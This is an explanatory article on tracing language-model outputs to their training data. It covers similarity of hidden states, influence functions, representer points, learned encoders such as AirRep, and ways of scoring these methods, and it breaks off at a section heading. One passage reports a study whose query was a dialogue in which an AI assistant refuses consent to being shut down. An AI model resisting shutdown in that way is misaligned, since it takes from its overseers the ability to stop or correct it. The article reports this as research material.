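# Tracing a model's outputs to its training data by similarity in learned representations, and what this can do for safety

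## What it means to trace an output to its training data

Training data attribution scores the examples in a model's training set by how much each one contributed to a given output or behaviour. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the subject back to linear regression, where a single outlier can tilt the fitted line and a statistician wants to identify that point. With language models, the training set can contain billions of documents, and there are more reasons to trace an output to its sources. A developer may want to find the text behind a false statement, or the examples behind a harmful behaviour, in order to remove that data and retrain the model. A writer may want to be paid for work that contributed to an output.

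A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and mostly unsorted body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose, such as answering questions politely. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted an example. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training mostly consists of computing gradients and adjusting the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

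The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for every token. Each of these vectors is called a hidden state. More generally, a representation is any vector of internal activity that a model produces for an input.

### Nearest-neighbour lookup

Texts that a model handles in similar ways tend to have representations that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a document vector d,

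cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so the cosine compares only their directions. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

A nearest-neighbour lookup then takes four steps:

1. Run every training example through the model and keep one vector for each.
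2. Store the vectors.
3. Run the query through the same model and take its vector in the same way. The query is usually the output under investigation together with its prompt.
4. Compute the cosine between the query's vector and every stored vector, and return the examples in descending order.

Tracing outputs by similarity requires choosing which vector to keep. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes the version called RepSim, which keeps the final layer's hidden state at the last token. The paper also tests averaging the final-layer hidden states over all tokens. Other variants keep the same document vectors but change the query, for instance ranking examples by their projection onto a direction that represents a behaviour.

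Comparing representations is attractive because it takes relatively little computation. The model processes each training example once, and each new query then takes one more pass and many dot products. A method that compares gradients has to handle vectors with as many entries as the model has trainable parameters, unless it compresses them first.

### Resembling an output and contributing to it

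A document can be the "source" of an output in either of two senses, or both. It may resemble the output, because it states the same fact or uses the same phrases. Or it may have influenced the output, so that the same model trained without it would have answered differently. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) define both senses in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, calling the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

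Corroborative attribution compares the content of an output with the content of a source. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests: the source contains the output word for word, the output is a valid paraphrase of something in the source, or the output follows logically from the source. The source need not be in the training set. It would corroborate the same answer from another model equally well, because the tests don't depend on how a model was made.

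Contributive attribution considers only training data. It compares the model with a counterfactual one trained the same way but without the source. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in loss from a change in what the model claims. Their example is a model that answers "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". If the model would answer "3,475,000 meters" without a certain document, the claim is the same, so the document did not contribute under the claim-based definition. If it would instead answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim is different, so the document did contribute. A loss-based measure can flag the document in both cases, because it measures the change in the probability of the original wording, even when the meaning stays the same. The attribution methods that Worledge and colleagues surveyed all used the loss.

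People find resemblance easier to grasp, as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, but it does not show that the model relied on the text. Causal methods have the opposite drawback: they may return texts that look unconnected to the output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give a good example. Their query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the training passage with the highest estimated influence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew for reasons to leave. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. It shares few words with the query, and a search for texts about AI shutdown would have missed it. (These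 are estimates, made on the pretrained model and over only a fraction of its corpus. Nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model without the desert story.)

Hidden-state similarity measures resemblance, using the model's own vectors rather than a reader's judgement. Schoenegger and Roth distinguish gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of including an example in training, from representation-based methods, which assume that an example is influential if it lies close to the query. This assumption has mathematical support in special cases, representer points being the best known, but it has to be checked for a large language model.

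### Counterfactual influence

Checking it requires a definition of "made a difference". The standard one leaves the example out. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's predictions would change "if we did not have this training point". Write L(q; θ) for the loss on a query q of a model with parameters θ. Let θ be the parameters after training on everything, and θ₋z the parameters after training on everything except example z. The leave-one-out influence of z on q is

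LOO(z, q) = L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ)

A positive value means the loss on the query is higher when the model is trained without z, so z helped the model produce that output. The same definition works for a group of examples, where the value is the increase in loss after removing the whole group and retraining.

This method is infeasible at scale. Hammoudeh and Lowd count n + 1 complete trainings to score n examples, and even that assumes training is deterministic, which it usually isn't. Two runs on identical data start from different random parameters and take the examples in a different order, so they produce somewhat different models, and a single comparison mixes the effect of z with random variation. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's influence to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so ten times the precision requires about a hundred times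 as many models.

Removing a single training example has a small effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the output of a training procedure as a distribution over models, and reports leave-one-out experiments with a small network on a dataset about concrete. Removing one example shifted the distribution of the network's predictions in a predictable way, but the shift was tiny and showed up only across a very large number of retrained models.

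Leaving out many examples at once reduces the number of models that must be trained. Feldman and Zhang, whose method Hammoudeh and Lowd call Downsampling, trained thousands of models on random subsets, each with about 70% of the data. They scored an example by comparing the average loss of the models trained with it to the average loss of those trained without it, so every model contributed to every example's score. They used 2,000 models for the image collection ImageNet and 4,000 for the much smaller CIFAR-10. This is far fewer than one model per example, but training that many modern language models is still infeasible.

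### The influence-function formula

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. In place of deleting z, imagine giving it slightly more weight in the training loss, by an amount ε, and work out how fast the best parameters move as ε grows from zero. Under the right conditions calculus gives that rate exactly, and the chain rule turns it into a rate of change for the loss on the query:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

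The rightmost term, ∇L(z; θ), is the gradient of the loss on the training example z. It gives the direction in which extra weight on z would push the parameters. The gradient is large when the model still predicts z badly and nearly zero when the model already fits z perfectly.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the loss on the rest of the data would rise steeply, but not in directions where that loss would barely change. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

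∇L(q; θ) is the gradient of the loss on the query. Multiplying it by the rest of the formula isolates the part of the parameter change that affects this output. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient. If I(z, q) is negative, giving z more weight lowers the query's loss, so z is a helpful example. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out influence is −I(z, q)/n.

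Koh and Liang used this formula to show what a plain similarity search leaves out. They wrote out the full influence for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Removing the factor for the training loss and the inverse Hessian leaves essentially the dot product between the two inputs, with a sign for whether the labels match. If all the vectors have the same length, this is the nearest-neighbour score. They then tested it on handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training 7 counts as helpful to a test 7 and every 1 as harmful. But many of the 7s were actually harmful, because the classifier handled them so differently from the test image that they made it less confident that the image was a 7. Koh and Liang compared raw pixels, though, and comparing hidden states, which the model computes from the input, could do better.

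The estimate is very accurate for logistic regression. Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified digit, removed each in turn, retrained, and found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. But the derivation assumes that the parameters are at the unique minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, and large networks have no unique minimum and stop training before they reach one. The common fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted. Grosse and colleagues say that influence functions are poor at predicting how a neural network would change if it were retrained without a given example. They treat the formula as an estimate of a more local effect, which is how the model would shift if it had to fit z a little better while its parameters and other outputs stayed near their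 present values.

### One document with a copy

A small example shows how resemblance and influence can differ. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 0) and the training set holds three documents: A, with vector (0.9, 0.1); B, an exact copy of A; and C, with vector (0.5, 0.8). A's dot product with the query is 0.9 and its length is √0.82, or about 0.906, so its cosine similarity to the query is about 0.99. B's is the same. C's dot product is 0.5 and its length is about 0.943, so its cosine similarity is about 0.53. The lookup ranks A and B joint first, with C well below them.

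In an example with invented losses, A and B both contain the fact in the output, and the model learns it equally well from one copy or two. C contains background that helps slightly. With all three documents in training, the loss on the query is 0.2.

| Removed from training | Cosine of what was removed | Loss on the query | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 |
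| C | 0.53 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| A and B together | 0.99 each | 2.0 | +1.8 |

Leave-one-out influence ranks C first and gives the two documents that contain the fact a score of zero. Each is a complete substitute for the other, so removing only one of them doesn't change the result. Their zero scores therefore don't show that they had nothing to do with the output.

The losses are made up, but the problem is well known. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, raise a concern about two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Removing either owner's data changes little, so a royalty scheme based on leave-one-out scores would pay neither. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) includes a small synthetic dataset of clustered points in which the only point with a non-zero leave-one-out value is the one alone in its cluster. Bai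 and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, consider an idealised training set in which examples fall into groups and any member of a group can stand in for the rest. They prove that if every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out influence of every example is exactly zero. Real data is never that tidy, but web text contains many near-copies.

An obvious source can score low even when the training set contains no other copy of it. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) considers a query that is itself in the training set. Deleting that example may barely move the model's decision boundary if nearby examples already keep the boundary in place, while deleting an example less similar to the query but near the boundary can move it a lot.

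The influence function has the same problem. Identical documents have identical gradients, so A and B get identical scores. B also lowers A's score through the Hessian, because a second copy increases the curvature of the training loss in the direction that removing A would move the parameters. Adding up the scores doesn't recover the effect of removing both. *Bergson* (2026), the paper for an open-source attribution library, describes its methods' working assumption that the effect of removing a set roughly equals the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time. In the table, that sum is 0 for A and B, while the true effect is 1.8. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the same pattern for related examples in general, where the group's influence is usually larger than the sum of its members' influences.

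The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, handles copies better. It averages the effect of adding an example to each subset of the other examples. If C adds the same small benefit to every subset, A and B get 0.9 each and C gets 0.1. Wang and colleagues propose using it for royalties for this reason. Calculating it exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, so it is much more practical for a handful of copyright owners than for a billion web pages.

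### Recovery and retraining

Researchers score attribution methods in two main ways, and the difference matters for almost every result on hidden-state similarity.

In a recovery test, the researcher knows or assumes in advance which training examples are relevant, and measures how many of them the method ranks near the top. *Bergson* includes such a test on a synthetic dataset of facts, where the right answers are the documents that logically entail the query. It reports recall@k, the share of the right documents that appear in the first k results, and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first right document. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, mix harmful examples into a harmless fine-tuning set, take a harmful response from the resulting model as the query, and count how many harmful examples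 each method returns. They assume that the harmful examples are the most influential, which is sensible, but the recovery score depends on that assumption and cannot test it.

In a retraining test, the researcher removes or alters the examples that a method flagged, retrains the model, and measures whether its behaviour changes more than it does after removing the same number of random examples. The random control is necessary because removing any data changes a model a little.

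The linear datamodeling score is related to the retraining test but broader. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains on each, and records the loss on the query. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains several times per subset with different random seeds to average out random variation between runs. The researcher also adds up the attribution scores of each subset's members to get a prediction for that subset. The final score is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, which is 1 if the method ordered the subsets correctly, 0 if its order was no better than chance, and −1 if it reversed the order. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that such metrics usually require hundreds or even thousands of retrained models. *Bergson* offers its recovery test as a substitute for models too large to retrain that many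 times.

A recovery test can mislead as a stand-in for measuring whether an output depended on particular training documents, because it scores a method only on the content of the texts it finds. A keyword search such as BM25, which uses nothing from the model, can do well on the test, and would do just as well if the model had never trained on those documents. A high score therefore shows that a method finds texts of the right kind, but not that the model's output depended on them.

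In the three-document example above, if the grader lists A and B as relevant, cosine similarity has perfect recall in its first two results. The same cosines can also be scored by retraining on subsets of the documents. If each subset leaves out one document, the cosines have the highest sum for {A, B}, so the method predicts the lowest loss there. The measured loss is instead the highest of the three, and the rank correlation is −1. If each subset leaves out two documents, the method predicts that only C will do badly alone, C does do badly, and the correlation is +1. So the same ranking gets a perfect recovery score but either the worst or the best possible retraining score, depending on how much data the tester removes. *Better Hessians Matter* calls the choice of this fraction crucial for a more practical reason, which is that removing too little data leaves no signal to measure.

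The two kinds of score can also differ in real models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) measured linear datamodeling scores on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, using 100 training subsets, and found low correlations for earlier representation-based methods. Their scores poorly predicted how the loss changed when the training data changed, even if the methods are good at retrieving some kinds of examples.

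Retraining tests can also miss a document's influence when the corpus contains copies of it. If a developer deletes one flagged document, retrains the model and sees no change, she can't rule out that document as a source until she has also searched the corpus for duplicates.

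## When closeness in a model's representations tracks influence: representer points and AirRep

Under certain conditions, a model's output exactly equals a sum over its training examples, where each term is a weight times the similarity between the example's representation and the query's, measured by their dot product. Yeh, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for networks whose last step before the output is a matrix multiplication, which covers most classifiers.

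### The representer theorem

The proof splits the network in two. All the layers except the last turn an input x into a representation f(x). The last layer then computes one score per class, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities. For a single class, the last layer holds a vector of weights w, and the score for a query q is

s(q) = w · f(q)

Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples plus an L2 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights. Suppose also that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. For this class's weights, a zero gradient means

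(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ f(xᵢ) + 2λw = 0

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes as that example's score for the class rises. Solving for w gives

w = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ), where αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn)

So the last-layer weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' representations. Putting that sum into the formula for the score gives the theorem:

s(q) = Σᵢ αᵢ (f(xᵢ) · f(q))

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gᵢ is p − 1 when example i has the class as its label and p otherwise, where p is the probability the model gives the class on that example. Examples of the class therefore have positive weights, which are larger the worse the model fits them, and examples of other classes have negative weights.

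Suppose one training example has a dot product of 0.9 with the query and a weight of 0.05, so it adds 0.045 to the score. Another has a dot product of 0.4 and a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.24. A nearest-neighbour lookup returns the first example, although the second contributes more than five times as much. The weights can differ like this when the model fits the first example easily but still does badly on the second. Ranking by similarity gives the right order if all the weights are equal, and roughly the right order if they vary much less than the similarities do.

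A lookup also ignores the sign of the weight. Yeh and colleagues trained a classifier on animal photographs and found that it labelled 12 of 181 test images of antelopes as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those with the most negative terms for "antelope". These four photographs showed antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. A lookup could have returned the same four photographs, but it would not have shown that they lowered the antelope score.

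Another of their experiments supports the weights more than the similarities. They flipped 40% of the labels in a training set of cars and horses, then corrected labels in order of the size of αᵢ. This found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the retrained classifier was more accurate. But the ranking used only the weights, which a nearest-neighbour lookup ignores, and did not use similarity to a query.

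### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem divides one trained model's score among its training examples, but it doesn't predict the score of a model trained without one of them, because removing an example changes the weights on the others.

Two copies of the same example show the difference between contribution and leave-one-out influence. Suppose they are the whole training set, and each has a representation of 1 and a target score of 1. With a loss of ½(s − 1)² and λ = 0.125, the trained model gives a score of 0.8. Each copy has a weight of 0.4, so under the theorem each contributes 0.4, half the score. If we delete one copy and retrain, the remaining copy's weight rises to 0.8 and the score doesn't change, so the deleted copy's leave-one-out influence is zero.

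The theorem treats the representations f as fixed, although they too depend on the training data. A medical textbook might teach a network to tell diseases apart, and so shape its representation of every medical question, yet contribute only a tiny term to the sum for any one question. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that the underlying result is about linear models and applies to deep networks only when the last layer is treated as its own linear model. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts this as a drawback compared with influence functions, which use the whole network.

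The theorem is also limited to explaining the score a model computes before applying its final function, whereas most attribution methods explain a loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) finds it unclear how to use representer points to explain the loss on a test example.

Few trained networks meet the conditions, so Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer. They keep f, add the penalty, and train new last-layer weights to reproduce the original model's outputs. On the image collection CIFAR-10, the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. The refit took about 7 seconds, and each later query took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. However, the result is strictly a new model, and its weights αᵢ have a different meaning because they come from the gap between the refitted and original outputs rather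 than the gap between outputs and labels.

A large language model doesn't meet the conditions either, because its developers stop training well before the gradient reaches zero. Its last layer is a matrix multiplication that scores every token in the vocabulary, so refitting that layer is possible in principle. The sum would then have one term for every token position in the corpus, and the terms still wouldn't measure how the output would change if the corresponding training data were removed.

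### Which measure, and which layer

Without the weights, the results depend entirely on the similarity measure. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested 14 similarity measures in three ways, using image, text and tabular data. The first test compares how a measure ranks training examples when it uses a trained model and when it uses a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings are similar, the measure ignores what the model learned. Cosine similarity passed this test when computed on the last hidden layer, but failed when computed on all the hidden layers joined together.

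The same-class test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class that the model predicted for the query. The subclass test first merges the original classes at random into two large ones and trains a model to tell those two apart. It then checks whether the top example shares the query's original class. The average success rates were:

| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
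| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product of last hidden layer | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last hidden layer is much better than the raw inputs at finding the right class, but barely better at finding the right subclass. This is probably because, by that layer, the network has discarded much of the detail it doesn't need to choose between two classes.

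Dot products do badly because they depend on vector length. A training vector of length 50 with a cosine of 0.1 to the query scores higher than one of length 4 with a cosine of 0.9, because length times cosine is 5 for the first and 3.6 for the second. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few very long vectors ranked highest for queries of every class. Influence functions had the same problem with long gradients.

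The cosine of gradients avoids this, and it also uses the training labels, which hidden states do not contain. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the model's two errors, where an error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label. The error cosine is never negative for two examples with the same label but can be negative for examples with different labels, which helps explain the measure's near-perfect score on the same-class test.

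These tests measure whether an explanation seems reasonable to a user. An influential training example can belong to a different class from the test example, so the influence function's score of 0.372 is not evidence that it poorly predicts the effects of retraining.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) did test influence scores by retraining, and scores from the last layer did poorly. It used TracIn, which takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient at several points during training and sums the results. To save computation, researchers often use only the last layer's gradients. The paper attributes the poor results to a "cancellation effect". Nearly all examples use the same last-layer weights and push them in conflicting directions. Each push is large, so each example gets a large score, but the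 pushes mostly cancel out and the weights hardly move.

In a small classifier of news topics, the average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. The ratio of the gradients' total size to the distance the weights moved also rose, from 1,863 in the first layer to 2,966 in the last.

They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used for classification, on 50,000 news articles. For each test article, they removed the highest-scoring training examples, between 10 and 100 at a time, and retrained the model ten times for each number removed. On average, the model's prediction for the correct class fell by 0.016 with representer points, by 0.021 with last-layer TracIn, and by 0.166 with TracIn on the word embeddings, the network's first layer. It fell by 0.090 with a keyword-overlap score multiplied by a loss term, more than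 with any last-layer method. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where a single "not" can reverse the answer, the keyword score was nearly useless, but the word-embedding gradients still worked.

This is an argument for using first-layer gradients rather than first-layer hidden states. Unlike a word embedding alone, a gradient at the word embeddings reflects how the model used each word in context, because it has passed back through every later layer. Yeh and colleagues limit their finding to models trained as a whole to produce a classification score, and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

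### The linear datamodeling score

Representer points and hidden-state cosines use whatever vectors the model happens to have. A different approach is to train a set of vectors so that closeness predicts influence, which requires a measure of success. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the usual one, the linear datamodeling score, which compares predicted and actual results of retraining on random subsets. For a query q, equal-sized subsets S₁, …, Sₘ and attribution scores τᵢ, with higher meaning more helpful, it is

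LDS(q) = ρ( {−L(q; θ(Sⱼ))}, {Σ τᵢ over the examples i in Sⱼ} )

where θ(Sⱼ) stands for the parameters after training on Sⱼ and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation over the m subsets. With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σdⱼ² / (m(m² − 1)), where dⱼ is the difference between subset j's predicted and actual rank. If a method orders four subsets correctly except for swapping the best two, then Σdⱼ² = 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The final figure is the average over many queries. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to estimate it.

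In tests on an image classifier and a BERT language model, representation similarity often gave convincing-looking examples but could not make meaningful predictions about retrained models.

The score uses only ranks, so multiplying every τᵢ by a hundred leaves it unchanged. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions had a high rank correlation with the effects of retraining but were far off in size. This matters to a developer who wants to know how much removing some data would reduce a harmful behaviour, not just which data to remove first.

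The best scores are now above 0.95. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact influence function by differentiating through the entire training run. In tests that dropped random sets of 1% of the data, it scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B, where the existing methods tested did no better than guessing. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, which removes the random variation between training runs that normally limits how high any method can score. *Bergson*'s developers retrained GPT-2 400 times and obtained scores for MAGIC similar to the published ones.

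### How AirRep learns its vectors

Sun and colleagues' *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* presents AirRep, which uses a small, separate model called an encoder to turn each text into a vector. The encoder starts as GTE-Small, a 30-million-parameter model trained for text search and text similarity, and is then trained further so that its vectors predict the effects of fine-tuning. The vectors therefore come from the encoder, not from the hidden states of the model under investigation.

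The training signal comes from many small fine-tuning runs:

1. Sample 100,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples from a large dataset.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 from the training examples.
3. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on each subset, and record each resulting model's loss on every validation example.
4. For each validation example, subtract the average loss over the 100 models, divide by the variance, and reverse the sign. A high value now means that the subset helped with this example more than most subsets did.

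Sun and colleagues repeated this 100 times, which makes 10,000 fine-tuned models. They then trained the encoder to put pairs of subsets in the right order. If subset 1 helped more than subset 2 on some validation example, and AirRep gives them scores f₁ and f₂, the encoder's loss is

−w log σ(f₁ − f₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when f₁ is well above f₂. The weight w is the measured gap between the subsets. It is set to zero for gaps below 0.1, which may be random variation, and capped at 5 so that outliers don't dominate.

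To score a group, AirRep takes a weighted average of its members' scores instead of adding them up. Write aᵢ for the dot product between the query's vector and example i's vector. The group's score is

f = Σᵢ βᵢ aᵢ, where βᵢ = exp(|aᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(|aⱼ|)

Examples with large dot products, positive or negative, get most of the weight. This matters when the data contains copies. Suppose A and B are copies, each with a dot product of 3, and C is a background example with a dot product of 0.5. The group of all three scores 2.90. Without B it scores 2.81, and without both A and B it scores 0.50. Adding up the dot products instead gives 6.5, 3.5 and 0.5, which wrongly makes losing one copy half as bad as losing both. But the weights depend only on how each example compares with the query, so two quite different documents with the same dot product would be treated like two copies.

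### AirRep's accuracy

Sun and colleagues measured linear datamodeling scores on four fine-tuning datasets. They had not used any of the evaluation data to train AirRep. FLAN is a collection of 66 language tasks, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions with responses, and SafeRLHF contains responses labeled safe or unsafe. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
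| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AirRep | 384 | 21.1 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 46.1 |
| LoGra (compressed gradients) | 18,432 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 |
| TF-IDF (keywords) | – | 2.5 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 24.9 |
| GTE-Small, before AirRep's training | 384 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 26.8 |
| Last-layer hidden states, averaged over tokens | 896 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11.9 |

AirRep narrowly beats LoGra, an efficient version of the influence function, on FLAN and Tulu, and beats it by a wide margin on Alpaca and SafeRLHF. The model's own hidden states have almost no predictive value on FLAN, Tulu and Alpaca. AirRep's average of 26 is still far below the 96 or 97 that MAGIC reached, although part of that gap comes from the random variation that Ilyas and Engstrom removed.

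Most of the improvement comes from training the encoder. GTE-Small averages 7.7 over the four datasets. Training it with a plain average over each group raises this to 19.8, and using a weighted average instead raises it to 26.2. Using the weighted average with the untrained GTE-Small hardly helps.

AirRep also worked well for selecting training data. For each FLAN task, Sun and colleagues selected the 1,000 examples with the best AirRep scores and fine-tuned a model on those alone. These models performed about as well as models trained on gradient-selected data or on all the data. Selecting data by gradients took longer than training on all of it.

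On SafeRLHF, the results depend on the test. Text similarity alone does about as well as LoGra on the linear datamodeling score. Before AirRep's training, GTE-Small matched LoGra without using anything from the target model, and keywords came close. AirRep's training then raised GTE-Small's score from 26.8 to 46.1, although the training data, a conversation dataset called UltraChat, contains no harmful content.

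Sun and colleagues also ran a version of Hanawa's same-class test, checking whether the top-ranked training example had the same safety label as the query. GTE-Small scored 90.6%, AirRep 87.2% and LoGra 83.2%. AirRep's training therefore made the encoder slightly worse at finding examples with the right safety label, though it made it much better at predicting the effects of fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues think the label score fell because UltraChat lacks harmful content. On the FLAN version of the test, where the label is the task, training raised accuracy from 50.6% to 86.4%.

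### What the training signal costs

Producing the 10,000 fine-tuned models took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training the encoder took about 5 more, for a total of 200 GPU-hours. Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times faster than LoGra and stores 48 times fewer numbers. At four bytes per number, a billion documents would take up about 1.5 terabytes instead of 74.

Sun and colleagues also tested a version of AirRep that takes less compute to train. Its encoder, trained on about 100,000 examples, matches a smaller LoGra that stores 1,152 numbers per example. Including training time, both methods take 5.6 GPU-hours to process about 475,000 examples. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep can process over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. At that rate, LoGra would process roughly 17 million examples in the 200 GPU-hours that the full version of AirRep needs before it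 can score anything. Training an encoder therefore makes sense for a very large collection, or when many investigations will share the encoder, but not for a single small fine-tuning set.

An encoder trained on signals from one model seems to work for other models too. The encoder trained on signals from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave results comparable to those of the best gradient methods for Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also beat LoGra on LLaMA-1B, which is from a different model family, even when LoGra used LLaMA-1B's own gradients. However, all of these tests were on fine-tuning, and Sun and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

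Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish between predicting how a training procedure would behave on average with different data and predicting how one particular model would have behaved. AirRep predicts the average effect from the texts alone, so it gives the same ranking for every model, including one that learned a behaviour in an unusual way. This ranking is good enough for choosing what to train on next, but it is weaker evidence about why a specific model produced a specific output.

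In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) avoid the thousands of fine-tuning runs by training an encoder to reproduce the rankings that a target model's gradients give. They tested it on finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, with a score that reaches 1 if every toxic example ranks above every harmless one. Influcoder scored 0.65 and 0.71 on two versions of the task, close to the 0.66 and 0.76 of LESS, a gradient method, and well above the 0.40 and 0.42 of hidden-state similarity. Setting up the encoder took four to six minutes and scoring took two, while LESS took 80 minutes.

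The encoder can only be as good as the gradient comparison it copies, and that comparison leaves out the inverse Hessian. Kachler and colleagues also report that accuracy drops significantly on kinds of data missing from the encoder's training set, and they recommend gradient methods for arbitrary data. This is a serious limitation for tracing unexpected behaviour, because the investigator may not know what kinds of data to train the encoder on.

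## Tracing stated facts to the documents that contain them

Facts are convenient for testing attribution because a reader can check whether a document states them. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task of fact tracing and the first benchmark for it. The task is to find the training examples from which a language model learned a fact that it states.

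### The first benchmark

Testing a tracing method requires knowing which documents a model learned each fact from, and nobody has such a record for pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues therefore fine-tuned mT5, an existing language model, to teach it facts from known sources. They used about 1.5 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences, with labels for the facts in each sentence. Then they kept only the questions that mT5 got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They reasoned that the model must have learned those answers from the sentences that state them, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences first.

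They compared three methods. For hidden-state similarity, they averaged a layer's output over the tokens and ranked examples by cosine similarity to the query. The gradient method was TracIn, with gradients scaled to the same length. The third method, BM25, scores an example by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight.

Scoring every example with the model-based methods would have cost too much. Each method instead ranked a shortlist containing all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples. A shortlist has fewer wrong examples to outrank than the full set, so the scores for TracIn and hidden states are upper limits. These are the mean reciprocal ranks:

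| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.64 | 0.996 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The invented facts relate 5,000 made-up entities, each with four names such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The training examples also paraphrase the relations, so a question and its source often use different words. This makes BM25 less accurate. Only 52% of its top ten results were correct, compared with 97% for hidden states.

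On the real facts, hidden-state similarity worked best when it used the output of the embedding layer, which represents words before the model has processed their context. Akyürek and colleagues take this to mean that the method works largely by matching similar words. BM25, which matches words more directly, performed better.

### Removing the sentences that state a fact

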